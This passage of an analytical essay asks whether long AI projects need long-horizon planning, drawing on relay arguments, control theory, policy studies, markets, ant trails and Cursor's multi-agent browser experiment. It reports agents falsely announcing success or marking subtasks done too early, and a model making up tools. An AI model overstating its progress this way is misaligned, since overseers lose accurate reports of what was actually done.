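times the usual labour. If catching up takes one day of a five-day week, that is 1.25 times. If it takes six hours of an eight-hour shift, it is four times. The relay reaches the cap when catching up takes 99% of the shift, and if catching up takes longer than the shift, no number of people will finish the project. Yudkowsky's agents, who spend each day learning algebra from the beginning, are in that last situation. (The formula leaves out mistakes that people make because they know so little about the project, and these may cost more than the catching up.)

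Under Greenblatt's definition, the relay has no permanent manager, so whoever divides the work also leaves after a week. If such a relay finishes a project, nobody had to plan for longer than a week at a time. The decomposed time horizon is therefore a better test of whether planning is a short task than an ordinary time horizon is. But neither Greenblatt nor the commenter ran such a relay, so the figures of a few days or a week are guesses.

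The commenter concluded from the guess that AI models do well on these tasks largely because the tasks are easy to divide and delegate, and expected less impressive results on tasks that are not. Greenblatt replied that even a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary time horizon of one week would matter much less. He also thought that models might become better than people at working in relays, since they can absorb a written description of a complicated project very quickly. In the formula, this would make c smaller for a model than for a person.

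The commenter agreed that models with short horizons, perhaps even existing ones, could have large effects if developers trained them more broadly and did a lot of tedious engineering. The two therefore disagreed more about how to describe what short shifts can achieve on easily checked software than about how much they can achieve. Greenblatt said he was quite uncertain how much a relay could accomplish on the tasks that matter most to them, even with far more labour.

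### What goes into a short plan

Greenblatt's own projects seem to show how short planning can be. In the Redwood Research version of the post, he says he spent one or two hours writing guidance for programming projects on which the AI then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of work. Two hours is about 0.4% of three working months. But he left most of the division of the work to the AI and the harness he had built for it. His guidance covered which goals to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use, and he could reuse much of it on other tasks.

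Two hours of writing can depend on many years of experience. Greenblatt's two hours don't include the time he spent learning which measures of progress make sense and how AI models tend to go wrong. The same applies to knowledge of a particular workplace. According to AI Futures Project, METR once chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. A newcomer may therefore need a month of learning before they can write a plan that an established employee writes in an afternoon.

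As with Yudkowsky's challenge, this matters less for a model that already has the general knowledge from training. The model may also be able to read a project's history in minutes, but only if somebody has written it down.

How long a plan takes to write is also a poor measure of how hard it is to write well. A chess grandmaster can choose a good plan in seconds, and a beginner with a whole day would probably choose a worse one. Even the time a task takes skilled people doesn't always track how difficult it is for models. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes.

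Greenblatt's experience suggests that this matters for planning. He thinks that models have poor judgement in many fields and that their judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He also expects 15 minutes of human advice every day or so to help the AI a lot, because its mistakes are often obvious even to someone who knows little about the project. If so, making a good planning decision can be a very short task, as the argument claims, and models may still be bad at it. Cutting the planning into smaller episodes wouldn't improve their judgement.

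### Learning to plan when results come late

One possible reason for poor judgement is that models get little practice at decisions whose results appear late. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra defined a task's effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. When a model predicts the next word of a text, its guess can be checked against the real word immediately. When it plans a 1,000-hour project, the quality of the plan may not be clear until the work is done, even if the plan took only an hour to write.

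Practice at planning therefore takes far more work than the planning itself. Ten thousand practice plans for 1,000-hour projects would require ten million hours of execution, though developers could reduce that by stopping obvious failures early. The results would also be noisy, since a good plan can fail because of a mistake in execution. If one way of planning succeeds 50% of the time and another 40%, developers would need nearly 400 projects planned each way to have a good chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

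Human planners don't get thousands of attempts either. An architect may see a few dozen large projects in a career. But as AI Futures Project points out, people learn much more from each example than current models do. They may also have inherited some ability to pursue long-term goals from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. An AI company can't make up for this with volume alone, because a billion runs through a ten-hour computer game would take ten billion hours.

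Developers can reduce the problem. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests treating training as several phases, each with its own horizon. A model might then learn most of what it knows about planning from written plans and accounts of past projects, where it gets feedback on every word. It might need only a little practice with real outcomes. Developers could also ask experts to grade plans before anyone carries them out, but the experts would need the foresight that the model is supposed to learn.

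Training on smaller projects takes fewer resources, and Greenblatt thinks that what models learn from such tasks may transfer to larger ones without much difficulty. But he doubts that judgement currently transfers well from one field to another. Even within one field, a model that practises only on week-long projects will learn to avoid the ways of dividing work that cause trouble within a week. Suppose it decides that the browser should compute every position once, after the scripts have finished, and pages that break this rule turn up in the sixth month. Its training will never have penalised that kind of mistake.

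## The case for replanning step by step instead of planning the whole

Perhaps nobody has to divide the whole browser project in advance. A planner could choose a few hours of work, have an executor do the first hour, look at the result, and choose again. When a script reads a position that the layout code hasn't updated, the planner sees a broken page and changes the design. It doesn't have to foresee the problem, as long as it notices the mistake before much else depends on it.

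If replanning step by step works, it answers the objection that dividing a task well requires foresight, because the planner can learn about dependencies as they come up. It also keeps every round of planning short, including the first. But choices that each look good a few hours ahead may not add up to a good project. Control engineers have studied a mathematical version of this problem for decades, because they also run machines by replanning at each step.

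### Plan, act once, plan again

The general name for this method is receding-horizon replanning, and engineers call their version model predictive control. A controller for a building's heating might work like this:

1. It measures the temperature of the rooms.
2. It uses a weather forecast to work out the cheapest acceptable heating schedule for the next H steps, for example 24 steps of 15 minutes.
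3. It carries out only the first 15 minutes of the schedule.
4. It measures again and makes a new schedule, which reaches 15 minutes further into the future.

At the second stage the controller chooses its next H actions to minimise

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H + V(s_H)

where c₁ is the cost of the first step, c₂ the cost of the second, and so on, and s_H is the state in which the short plan ends. V is the terminal cost, an estimate of how much it will cost to carry on from that state. Without a terminal cost, the controller would treat any warmth left after six hours as worthless, and would plan to switch the heating off shortly before then. It would rarely carry out that part of the plan, since it makes a new one every 15 minutes. But if the horizon is short enough, the mistake affects the first step too.

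### When a short lookahead loses almost nothing

For some systems, looking a few steps ahead is nearly as good as knowing the whole future. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, proved this for systems that follow the equation

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where x is the state, u is the controller's action and w is an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The cost of each step rises with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the effort. The controller knows the next H disturbances exactly. Its regret is the difference between what it pays over T steps and the least it could have paid if it had known every disturbance from the start. This regret is at most of the order of

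λ^(2H)·T + 1

where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the system. If λ is 0.5, each extra step of lookahead divides the first term by four. Five steps of lookahead bring that term down to about 1 for a task of 1,000 steps, and ten are enough for a task of a million. If projects behaved like this, a planner could handle a vastly longer one by looking only slightly further ahead.

However, the controller in this proof has the advantage of a terminal cost that equals the exact long-run cost of continuing from the end state without further disturbances. Finding that cost requires solving an equation that covers the system's whole future, so the long problem is already solved except for the disturbances.

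Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, did without this advantage. They let the system and its costs change over time, and their regret result allows a terminal cost of zero everywhere, which means the controller needs no estimate of costs beyond its lookahead. Once the lookahead is long enough, the regret still shrinks in proportion to λ^H, because in these systems the effect of a change at one time on the best action at another shrinks exponentially with the gap between them. A disturbance a hundred steps away hardly affects what the controller should do now, so ignoring it adds hardly any regret.

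Lin and colleagues' proof assumes that costs are smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that moving away from the target always raises the cost and that there are no thresholds. It also assumes that the controller can steer from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps, d, that its predictions are exact, and that nothing limits its states or actions.

A large software project probably breaks all of these assumptions. A browser may display no pages until several of its parts work together, which is a threshold. Once outside developers rely on an interface, the company can't easily withdraw it. The project also has a budget, and nobody can predict exactly what the work will require.

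A controller that is slow to change direction also needs a longer lookahead. In the formula of Lin and colleagues, λ is a number below 1 raised to the power 1/(2d − 1). If that number is 0.5 and the controller can reach any state in one step (d = 1), each extra step of lookahead halves λ^H. If reaching some states takes ten steps (d = 10), halving λ^H takes 19 extra steps, even with the other constants unchanged.

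Other results relax some of the assumptions. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) finds a similar exponential decline for changing Markov decision processes, a much broader class of problems in which actions have random outcomes. This result requires an extra assumption and exact predictions. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) allows inexact predictions and shows that errors about distant steps matter exponentially less than errors about the next few.

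Poor predictions are also a reason not to plan too far ahead. In simulations from *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), a lookahead of 10 steps was too short for good control. But when predictions were least accurate, regret was lowest with a lookahead of 20 steps and rose unevenly as the lookahead increased from 30 to 100. If nobody can predict much about the sixth month of a project, a detailed plan for that month may therefore be worse than no plan.

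### A tool that the planner never buys

Jobs on which short lookahead fails badly are easy to construct. Suppose a job lasts 20 periods and each period costs 2. For a single payment of 5, the planner can buy a tool that immediately reduces the cost of each period to 1. Buying it at the start makes the total 5 + 20 = 25, compared with 40 without it.

A planner that looks four periods ahead compares 5 + 4 = 9 with 4 × 2 = 8 and doesn't buy the tool. It repeats this comparison every period until the job is nearly over, when the tool is an even worse purchase, and it pays 40 in total. Replanning doesn't help, because every period costs exactly what the planner expected, so it never sees evidence of its mistake.

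The loss stays at 15 as the lookahead grows from one period to four, rather than shrinking gradually. At five the two options tie, and at six the planner buys the tool immediately and loses nothing. In general, the lookahead must be longer than the price of the tool divided by the saving per period, so a tool that costs 50 and saves 1 per period requires a lookahead of more than 50 periods.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove more generally that any planner that chooses each action by an immediate score achieves nothing on some tasks where another choice would have achieved an arbitrarily large amount. They also show that looking one step ahead avoids some of these traps. But for any fixed lookahead, making the tool expensive enough creates a new trap.

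Adding a terminal cost to the four-period plan corrects the choice without lengthening the plan. The remaining 16 periods will cost 16 with the tool and 32 if the planner never buys it, so the totals are 9 + 16 = 25 with the tool and 8 + 32 = 40 without it.

This estimate can be very rough. Within the four periods, buying costs only 1 more than not buying, so the planner chooses correctly if it credits the tool with any later savings above 1, and the true savings are 16. Correcting the mistake late also adds little in this example, only 1 to the total for each period of delay. A planner that buys the tool after seven periods pays 32.

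### Whether the estimate is foresight under another name

Step-by-step replanning still largely requires long-horizon competence, because the planner has to judge an early choice by its effect on the rest of the job, as it does when it counts 16 periods of savings from a tool. A planner that can't make that estimate won't learn to by replanning more often.

Still, estimating roughly how good one situation is takes much less foresight than making a full plan, because the estimate doesn't have to specify what to do next. The planner can also get such estimates from other people. Chess players learn that a rook is worth about five pawns, and they use this to judge positions without working out how the extra material will win the game. Programmers learn that automated tests usually save more time than they take. Like the structure of an existing browser, these rules come from finished work and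 are less reliable for a new kind of project.

In AI programming, the estimate is often the share of tests that the program passes. This works well if the tests cover what the finished program has to do. But a browser with a simple design that computes every position only once will probably pass more tests in the first month than a more complicated one that can update positions at any time. A planner that values each state by its passing tests will therefore choose the simpler design, for the same reason that the planner above does not buy the tool.

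### Muddling through

Political scientists have had much the same argument about governments. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom described two ways an official might make policy on inflation. The official could list everything he values, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, rank these values, and compare every possible policy by its effects on all of them. Or he could compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and expect to choose again later. Lindblom thought that officials work in the second way, and are mostly right to, because nobody knows enough to use the first.

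His case for small steps resembles the case for replanning. An official who stays close to existing policy can predict the results from experience, test each prediction before relying on the next, and usually undo a mistake quickly.

Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that making small changes to present policy works only if that policy is already fairly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. Otherwise, the small changes available may all be bad, and past experience is a poor guide to their results. A new kind of software project is in a similar position, since there may be no satisfactory earlier version to adjust.

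Paul Schulman argued in 1975 that some policies can't work in small pieces. His main example was the American space programme, which needed a huge commitment of money and people before it could achieve its goal. Half the effort would not have achieved half the goal. Such a programme violates the assumption that costs have no thresholds, and a planner that took only steps with a visible early benefit would probably never start it.

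Lindblom defended his view in 1979 by pointing out that a quick series of small changes can alter a policy more than a large reform that happens once in a generation. This is a good reply to the charge that muddling through favours the status quo, but it doesn't help with the space programme, where the early steps are worth little without the later ones.

In 1967, Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning. He compared it to observing the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and one that takes detailed images of areas chosen from the first camera's view. An official would likewise review the whole field roughly from time to time, use that review to make the few fundamental decisions, and proceed by small steps between them. These writers argued mainly from cases and general experience, so their work shows where replanning might fail but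 not how often.

### What happens when AI agents replan

Early AI agents based on language models mostly worked one step at a time. In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes down some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result, and repeats. ADaPT, from Prasad and colleagues in 2023, splits a task only after an executor has tried the whole thing and failed. A planner then divides the task into subtasks and treats each in the same way. No one has to judge in advance how finely to divide the task, although the executor has to recognise when it has failed.

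In Plan-and-Act (Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a high-level plan, another carries it out, and the planner revises the plan as results arrive. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, objected that this makes the planner reconsider the whole project whenever something small goes wrong. In their alternative, Task-Decoupled Planning, a supervisor graphs which subtasks depend on which. A planner and an executor then work on one subtask at a time, and see only its description, the results it depends on, and their own actions on it so far. If something goes wrong, they replan only that subtask. The supervisor revises the graph after each batch of subtasks.

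Li and colleagues compared four ways of planning on 100 tasks from HotpotQA and 100 from ScienceWorld, using two models that are now fairly old. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. ScienceWorld is a text simulation in which agents carry out simple experiments and earn points for partial progress.

| Method | Way of planning | HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | HotpotQA, GPT-4o | ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | ScienceWorld, GPT-4o |
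|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One step at a time | 72% | 73% | 58.3 | 50.6 |
| Initial plan only | Whole plan, never revised | 55% | 61% | 39.3 | 38.8 |
| Plan-and-Act | Whole plan, revised as results arrive | 57% | 48% | 45.4 | 49.7 |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | Graph of subtasks, each with its own plan | 73% | 69% | 56.2 | 53.2 |

A plan that nobody revises did worst in three of the four columns, which supports the case for replanning. But the most elaborate method was no better than ReAct, since differences of a few points could easily be chance with 100 tasks. Task-Decoupled Planning did use far less text than Plan-and-Act. Its output was 82% shorter on HotpotQA and 70% to 75% shorter on ScienceWorld. (These savings are relative to Plan-and-Act, not ReAct.)

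Plan-and-Act scored only 48% with GPT-4o mainly because it often failed to deliver an answer within the limit of 30 steps. Of the answers it delivered, 81% were correct, which implies that it answered only about 59 of the 100 questions. Replanning the whole task repeatedly may have used up the steps it needed to do the work. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Plan-and-Act, because its inventors trained a model specially to plan, while Li and colleagues used the same general models for every method.

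On a third test, TravelPlanner, every method failed almost completely. The agent has to plan a trip that meets many requirements, including a budget that covers flights, hotels and meals. The best result was 3 of 120 trips meeting every requirement, and Task-Decoupled Planning managed at most one with either model, though newer models may do much better. The budget links every subtask to every other, so isolating them presumably helps little.

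Replanning after every step is often unnecessary. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested four models on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. Each model worked in two ways, either choosing one lookup at a time or planning every lookup at the start and replanning only if a lookup failed. Planning everything at the start was more accurate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it generally used a third to a half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

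There were large exceptions in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5% on one dataset when it planned the whole task, but 69.1% when it planned step by step. When planning step by step, it often repeated a failed lookup unchanged, perhaps because planning a single step didn't make it reconsider its approach. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-235B did better step by step, scoring 61.5% compared with 51.7% with a full plan.

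These results show that a model doesn't have to replan constantly, but it may still need to replan sometimes. A failed lookup is also an unusually clear signal, because it returns nothing and so shows immediately that the plan needs changing. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks for similar reasons, and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful where an agent has to explore.

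Weaker models seem to benefit most from planning one step at a time. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), all ten models scored higher this way than when they planned the whole task. GPT-4o went from 27% to 73%, but Gemini 3 Pro only from 77% to 80%. With irrelevant tools added to the options, GPT-5's score fell 22 points when it planned the whole task and 7 when it planned step by step. Some of the difference may arise because a whole plan has more places for an error than a single step does.

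Replanning after exploration can improve a plan even when the new plan scores worse against a human's. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents wrote a plan for a task on a website, explored the site, and planned again. The share of plan steps that perfectly matched a human's fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) is less encouraging about frequent replanning. On 158 difficult web tasks, agents with a fixed plan were more consistent than agents that revised theirs as they went. Those that revised their plans often repeated actions, lost track of their progress, or marked subtasks as finished too early.

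Wang and colleagues' FLARE is the closest AI counterpart to model predictive control. By default it simulates about three steps ahead, uses a language model to judge the simulated outcomes, takes one action, and plans again. The language model's judgement serves roughly as the terminal cost. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time. An agent that searched ahead but committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, and FLARE reached 77.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking ahead and judging outcomes, and perhaps four points came from replanning after each action.

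The same researchers also built traps into question-answering tasks, with first moves that looked good but led nowhere useful. An agent that judged one step at a time took the trap 56% of the time, compared with 18% for FLARE. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the right first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap move. Even after ordinary errors, FLARE recovered only 30% of the time. Replanning helps an agent avoid a bad start, but it often can't help the agent recover from one.

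### Where replanning is enough

The theory and the experiments suggest that replanning suffices if steps are reversible, feedback is quick and accurate, and the planner has a usable measure of progress. The large programming tasks on which Greenblatt found AI models so capable mostly meet these conditions. An agent can restore an earlier version of the code in seconds, run the tests in minutes, and count how many pass.

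The speed of feedback greatly affects how much work a project takes, even when the planner's skill stays the same. Suppose that 2% of steps contain a wrong choice, and that someone then has to discard everything from the wrong step until its discovery. On average, 49 good steps come before each wrong one. Discarding 5 steps per mistake adds about 10% to the work, discarding 50 doubles it, and discarding 500 makes it about 11 times as much.

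Quick feedback is of little use if it is wrong. An agent that marks a subtask as finished too early will plan its next steps around work it hasn't done. Similarly, an agent building a browser can pass more and more tests and still produce something most people couldn't use, if the tests never check whether scripts can read the positions of elements on a page.

Replanning helps less with irreversible steps, such as deleting data, signing a contract, or publishing a file format that other people adopt, because the agent can see the result but can't undo it. The agent may also have to take such a step before it knows everything relevant. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes conservative planning, which uses only observed facts and may stop short of the goal, from aggressive planning, which produces a complete route to the goal despite what is unknown.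 Guessing does little harm if the agent can turn back, but it seems much wiser to stop and find out more before an irreversible step.

Late payoffs cause trouble even if every step is reversible. A planner can reject a good investment fifty times even though it could reverse its decision each time, and replanning more often only gives it more chances to make the same mistake.

The goal may also drift. Each new plan starts from the planner's current understanding of what the project is for, and small losses in that understanding accumulate. If a planner forgets 1% of the remaining requirements every time it replans, it will have about 61% of them after 50 rounds. Written notes and progress files can help if they are correct and the planner reads them.

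Some drift looks more like giving up than forgetting. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 50 long tasks that used online services. A planner checked the work after each step and corrected an agent that strayed. GPT-5.2 ranked first after the first turn but sixth by the end. The researchers report that it often abandoned systematic planning as early as the second turn and made up tools. Checking its progress at every step was evidently not enough to keep it on task.

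A planner could work in small steps most of the time and think much further ahead only before a commitment it can't undo or work whose benefits come late, much as Etzioni recommended for governments. But it would have to recognise those occasions, and they aren't always obvious. In building a browser, for example, the choice of when to compute positions looks like an ordinary programming decision until much of the other code depends on it.

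## The case that no central planner is needed

A planner that replans every hour still has to keep returning to the whole project. Some very large undertakings have no such planner. No one decides how much tin the world's factories will use next year, termites build tall mounds without an architect, and volunteers have written operating systems in their spare time. If AI agents could coordinate in one of these ways, a project might need only executors and something they can all see.

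### Prices and the tin shortage

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no single person ever has the knowledge needed to run an economy. One manager knows which machine is standing idle, and a shipping agent knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. Neither could report all such facts to a central planner in time to be useful. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without passing it on. Hayek's example was tin:

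1. A source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. It doesn't matter which.
2. Buyers compete for the tin that is left, and its price rises.
3. Each firm that uses tin decides how much it can do without. A firm with a good substitute switches, and a firm without one pays more.
4. Extra demand raises the prices of the substitutes, so the people who use those also economise.

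Hardly anyone in this chain has to know what happened to the tin. Teams building a browser could try something similar by trading hours of work. Suppose the layout team wants the scripting team to change an interface. If the change would save the layout team 50 hours and the scripting team asks for 30 hours of work in return, they should agree to the trade, and neither team has to understand the other's code.

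Prices can coordinate work this way only when somebody already knows the costs. When the layout team decides to compute every position once, nobody can price that decision correctly, because the pages that need a position computed again turn up months later. Tin also has a reliable price because many people trade it every day, while a project may need a particular interface only once.

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that markets are costly to use, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, whereas a manager can tell an employee to move to another department. If agreeing on terms takes two hours, it triples the total time for a one-hour task but adds only 2% to a 100-hour task. Firms therefore usually organise projects made of one-hour tasks internally. AI agents may be able to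 negotiate in seconds, which would make Coase's point much weaker for them. But most of what people buy comes from firms whose managers plan, so the economy is good evidence that thousands of planners can manage without another planner above them, but not that planning is unnecessary.

A market also chooses its own products, whereas a project has to reach a given result. If customers don't want a new kind of browser, companies make something else, and nobody counts this as a failure of the market. Suppose that several companies each divide up a new kind of program in their own way, each with an independent 3% chance that its division works. It would take 99 companies to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Customers would hardly notice the failures, but someone who needed that particular program would have to pay for them.

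### Whether workers with one goal need prices

People in firms and markets want different things, but copies of one AI model might not. Two participants in a debate about HCH, the idealised tree of people who delegate questions to copies of themselves, disagreed about how much this matters.

One person who had studied economic theories of the firm pointed out that they all depend on conflicting interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would vanish, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist.

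The other had read some of the same research but drew a different conclusion. He thought that a major limit on organisations is the difficulty of working out whose work contributed what, and that this is at least as much a problem of information as of incentives. Producers learn from prices what is worth making, which they would need to know even if they all shared one goal. In theory they could then manage without prices, but in practice prices would still be an efficient way to allocate resources.

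A third participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents had spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked, provided they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although the residents trusted one another to be honest, the payments still saved a great deal of negotiation. Colleagues at his workplace also sometimes named a price for a favour such as staying late, and a surprisingly high price could reveal an inconvenience that the person asking had not considered.

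The first participant accepted this, but replied that conflicting interests make matters worse, since each side then gains by misstating its price. He also thought that costly investigation is less of a problem for HCH, which has unlimited free labour. That is fair for an idealised tree, but real agents cost money. The house example is only an anecdote, but it shows that honest people with similar aims can still find prices useful. Shared goals remove the motive to lie about a cost, but someone still has to find out what it is. However, AI agents can read a long explanation quickly, so they may have less use for a single number than people do.

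### Termites and ant trails

The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites build. It means coordination through traces that workers leave in a shared environment, without direct instructions. On his account, termites at first drop pellets of soil more or less at random. A spot that collects several pellets attracts more and grows into a pillar. If two pillars stand close together, the termites build the tops towards each other until they meet in an arch. Each termite responds to the structure in front of it and so changes what the next termite will find.

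Later researchers made this precise for ants. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge to their food with two branches of equal length. Ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the stronger scent. If a ants have taken the first branch and b have taken the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first is roughly

(20 + a)² / ((20 + a)² + (20 + b)²)

The first ant has a 50% chance of taking the first branch. If the first ten ants all happen to take that branch, the eleventh has a 69% chance of taking it too. Once 80 ants have taken one branch and 20 the other, the next ant has an 86% chance of taking the more used one. An accidental difference therefore grows until nearly the whole colony uses one branch. If one branch is shorter, the ants on it return sooner, so scent builds up there faster and the colony usually settles on it, although no ant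 has compared the two.

The same feedback can make a bad choice permanent. After Argentine ants had established a trail on a long branch, researchers opened a shorter one, but most of the ants kept using the long branch. Programmers who build on existing code can get stuck in a similar way. If the first hundred changes to a browser depend on positions being computed once, the easiest next change will probably depend on it too.

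Termites can do without a planner mainly because natural selection has already found rules that work. Over millions of years, colonies whose members followed worse rules left fewer descendants. The rules produce only termite mounds. No such selection has taken place for a new kind of program, which also limits the comparison with Simon's stable parts in nature.

### Open-source work in layers

Open-source software is a closer comparison, because volunteers often build things that nobody has built before. James Howison and Kevin Crowston argued in 2014 that these volunteers mostly work by adding small layers to software that already runs. One programmer usually writes each layer alone, and it is useful as soon as it is finished, so nobody has to rely on someone else to complete it. When a task was too large for one person, the projects they studied tended to put it off instead of organising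 a team, and later layers sometimes made it small enough to do alone.

For example, a browser may lack printing because no volunteer has the months it would take to add it. Then a volunteer who wants to save web pages as documents writes code that divides a long page into sheets. Adding printing might now take a weekend. Nobody planned to split the work this way, and that volunteer may never have thought about printers.

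In 2002 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler explained why such projects can work without prices or managers. People usually know their own skills and interests better than a manager does, so they can choose their own tasks. He added that the project must divide into modules, many of them small enough that people will do them for little reward, and that combining the modules must take little effort. These conditions leave much of the planner's job in place. His argument covers how people choose among modules, but not how a project comes to have good ones.

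Often a founder or a small core team sets the structure. In 1991, Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and he kept the final say over the official version for decades. A volunteer can write a driver for a new device without understanding the rest of Linux because other people have already settled how drivers connect to it. Torvalds could follow the general design of Unix, which was about twenty years old when he started.

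Putting off hard tasks also takes time that many projects don't have. Volunteers can wait five years for printing support, but a company with a deadline usually can't. This approach also requires a first version worth adding to, and a browser doesn't have one until several of its parts work together.

### Cursor's equal agents

Cursor tried self-coordination on its browser project. Lin, the engineer who ran the project, writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Cursor, January 2026) that planning ahead at first seemed too rigid, because the right way to divide a large project isn't obvious at the start. Lin gives more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

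Lin began by asking a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to plan and build a browser engine, and repeatedly told it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and announced success when it was far from finished. He then had an agent draw up a graph of tasks and their dependencies, and started agents on these tasks by hand. They got more done, but the results were not much better, because the agents couldn't communicate with one another or comment on the project as a whole.

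The next system was a group of agents with equal roles and a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task, and recorded its progress. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file, but agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

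So far the problem was mainly access to the shared file, and Cursor largely solved it by removing the lock. Any agent could now read the file at any time, and an agent's change failed only if another agent had changed the file since it last read it. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole browser work, and they worked for long periods without making progress.

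This looks a lot like open-source volunteers putting off tasks too large for one person, except that the hard tasks apparently never became easy. Cursor presumably gave up much sooner than a community of volunteers would. Lin also says that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the model or the harness, so better instructions might have led equal agents to attempt harder tasks. The experiment is evidence that those models did not organise themselves under those instructions, and somewhat weaker evidence that equal agents can't organise themselves at all.

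### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

It took several attempts to make this work. In one version, a planner wrote out the whole approach and a lead agent carried it out through workers. The system could go only as fast as its slowest worker, and it couldn't change direction until the next cycle. In another, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed and merged code, and decided when the project was finished. This agent would stop working at random, do the work itself instead of delegating, or declare the project complete too early. Lin thinks it had too many jobs.

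In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. This is much like the nested planning sessions that add 11% to the labour of a large project. A worker sees only its own task. When the worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a note with the results and any concerns. By this stage Cursor had dropped the judge. It had also dropped an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it.

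The system ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At its busiest it saved about 1,000 changes an hour. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said the system used about 2,000 agents at its peak. He said most changes did not conflict, because the system divided the work into tasks that overlapped little.

People also did some of the dividing. One machine could run about 300 agents, so Cursor split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine. Nobody intervened during a run, but Lin rewrote the instructions between runs as he learned what had gone wrong.

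The agents also coordinated a good deal without the planners. Workers resolved their own merge conflicts. When Cursor required every change to be perfect, many agents tried to fix the same error and got in each other's way, so Cursor let workers leave small errors for others to fix. One agent needed a program to run JavaScript before other agents had finished writing theirs, so it brought in an existing one, planning to replace it later.

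Agents still drifted even with planners. They occasionally ran for far too long, and Cursor had to restart them periodically to stop them losing sight of the goal or focusing on too narrow a part of it. The first simple browser, which had no JavaScript, also had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames his own instructions. If he is right, the agents built what he asked for, and no planner anticipated the problem and objected.

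However, the mistake could be corrected. In a later run with more explicit instructions, agents reorganised the code into many self-contained parts. This badly broke the code, but they had it working again within days. When agents work this fast, correcting a bad division late takes much less time, although in this case people seem to have supplied the better instructions.

### What outsiders found in the browser

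All of this comes from a company that sells AI programming tools, so independent checks matter. In the first check, two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. The blogger also could not find a version among the last 100 changes that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Cursor's tolerance for small errors probably explains part of this, since a single error can stop a program from compiling.

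Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser, and Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got it to run. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly right, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. When Lin demonstrated the browser a few days later, JavaScript was switched off because the agents had not finished that part, so the browser did not yet have to handle the difficult connection between scripting and layout. A Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

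Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) looked at the code itself, which by then came to over three million lines. The firm gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because the components depended too closely on one another. (The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, and it has an interest in finding code that needs attention.)

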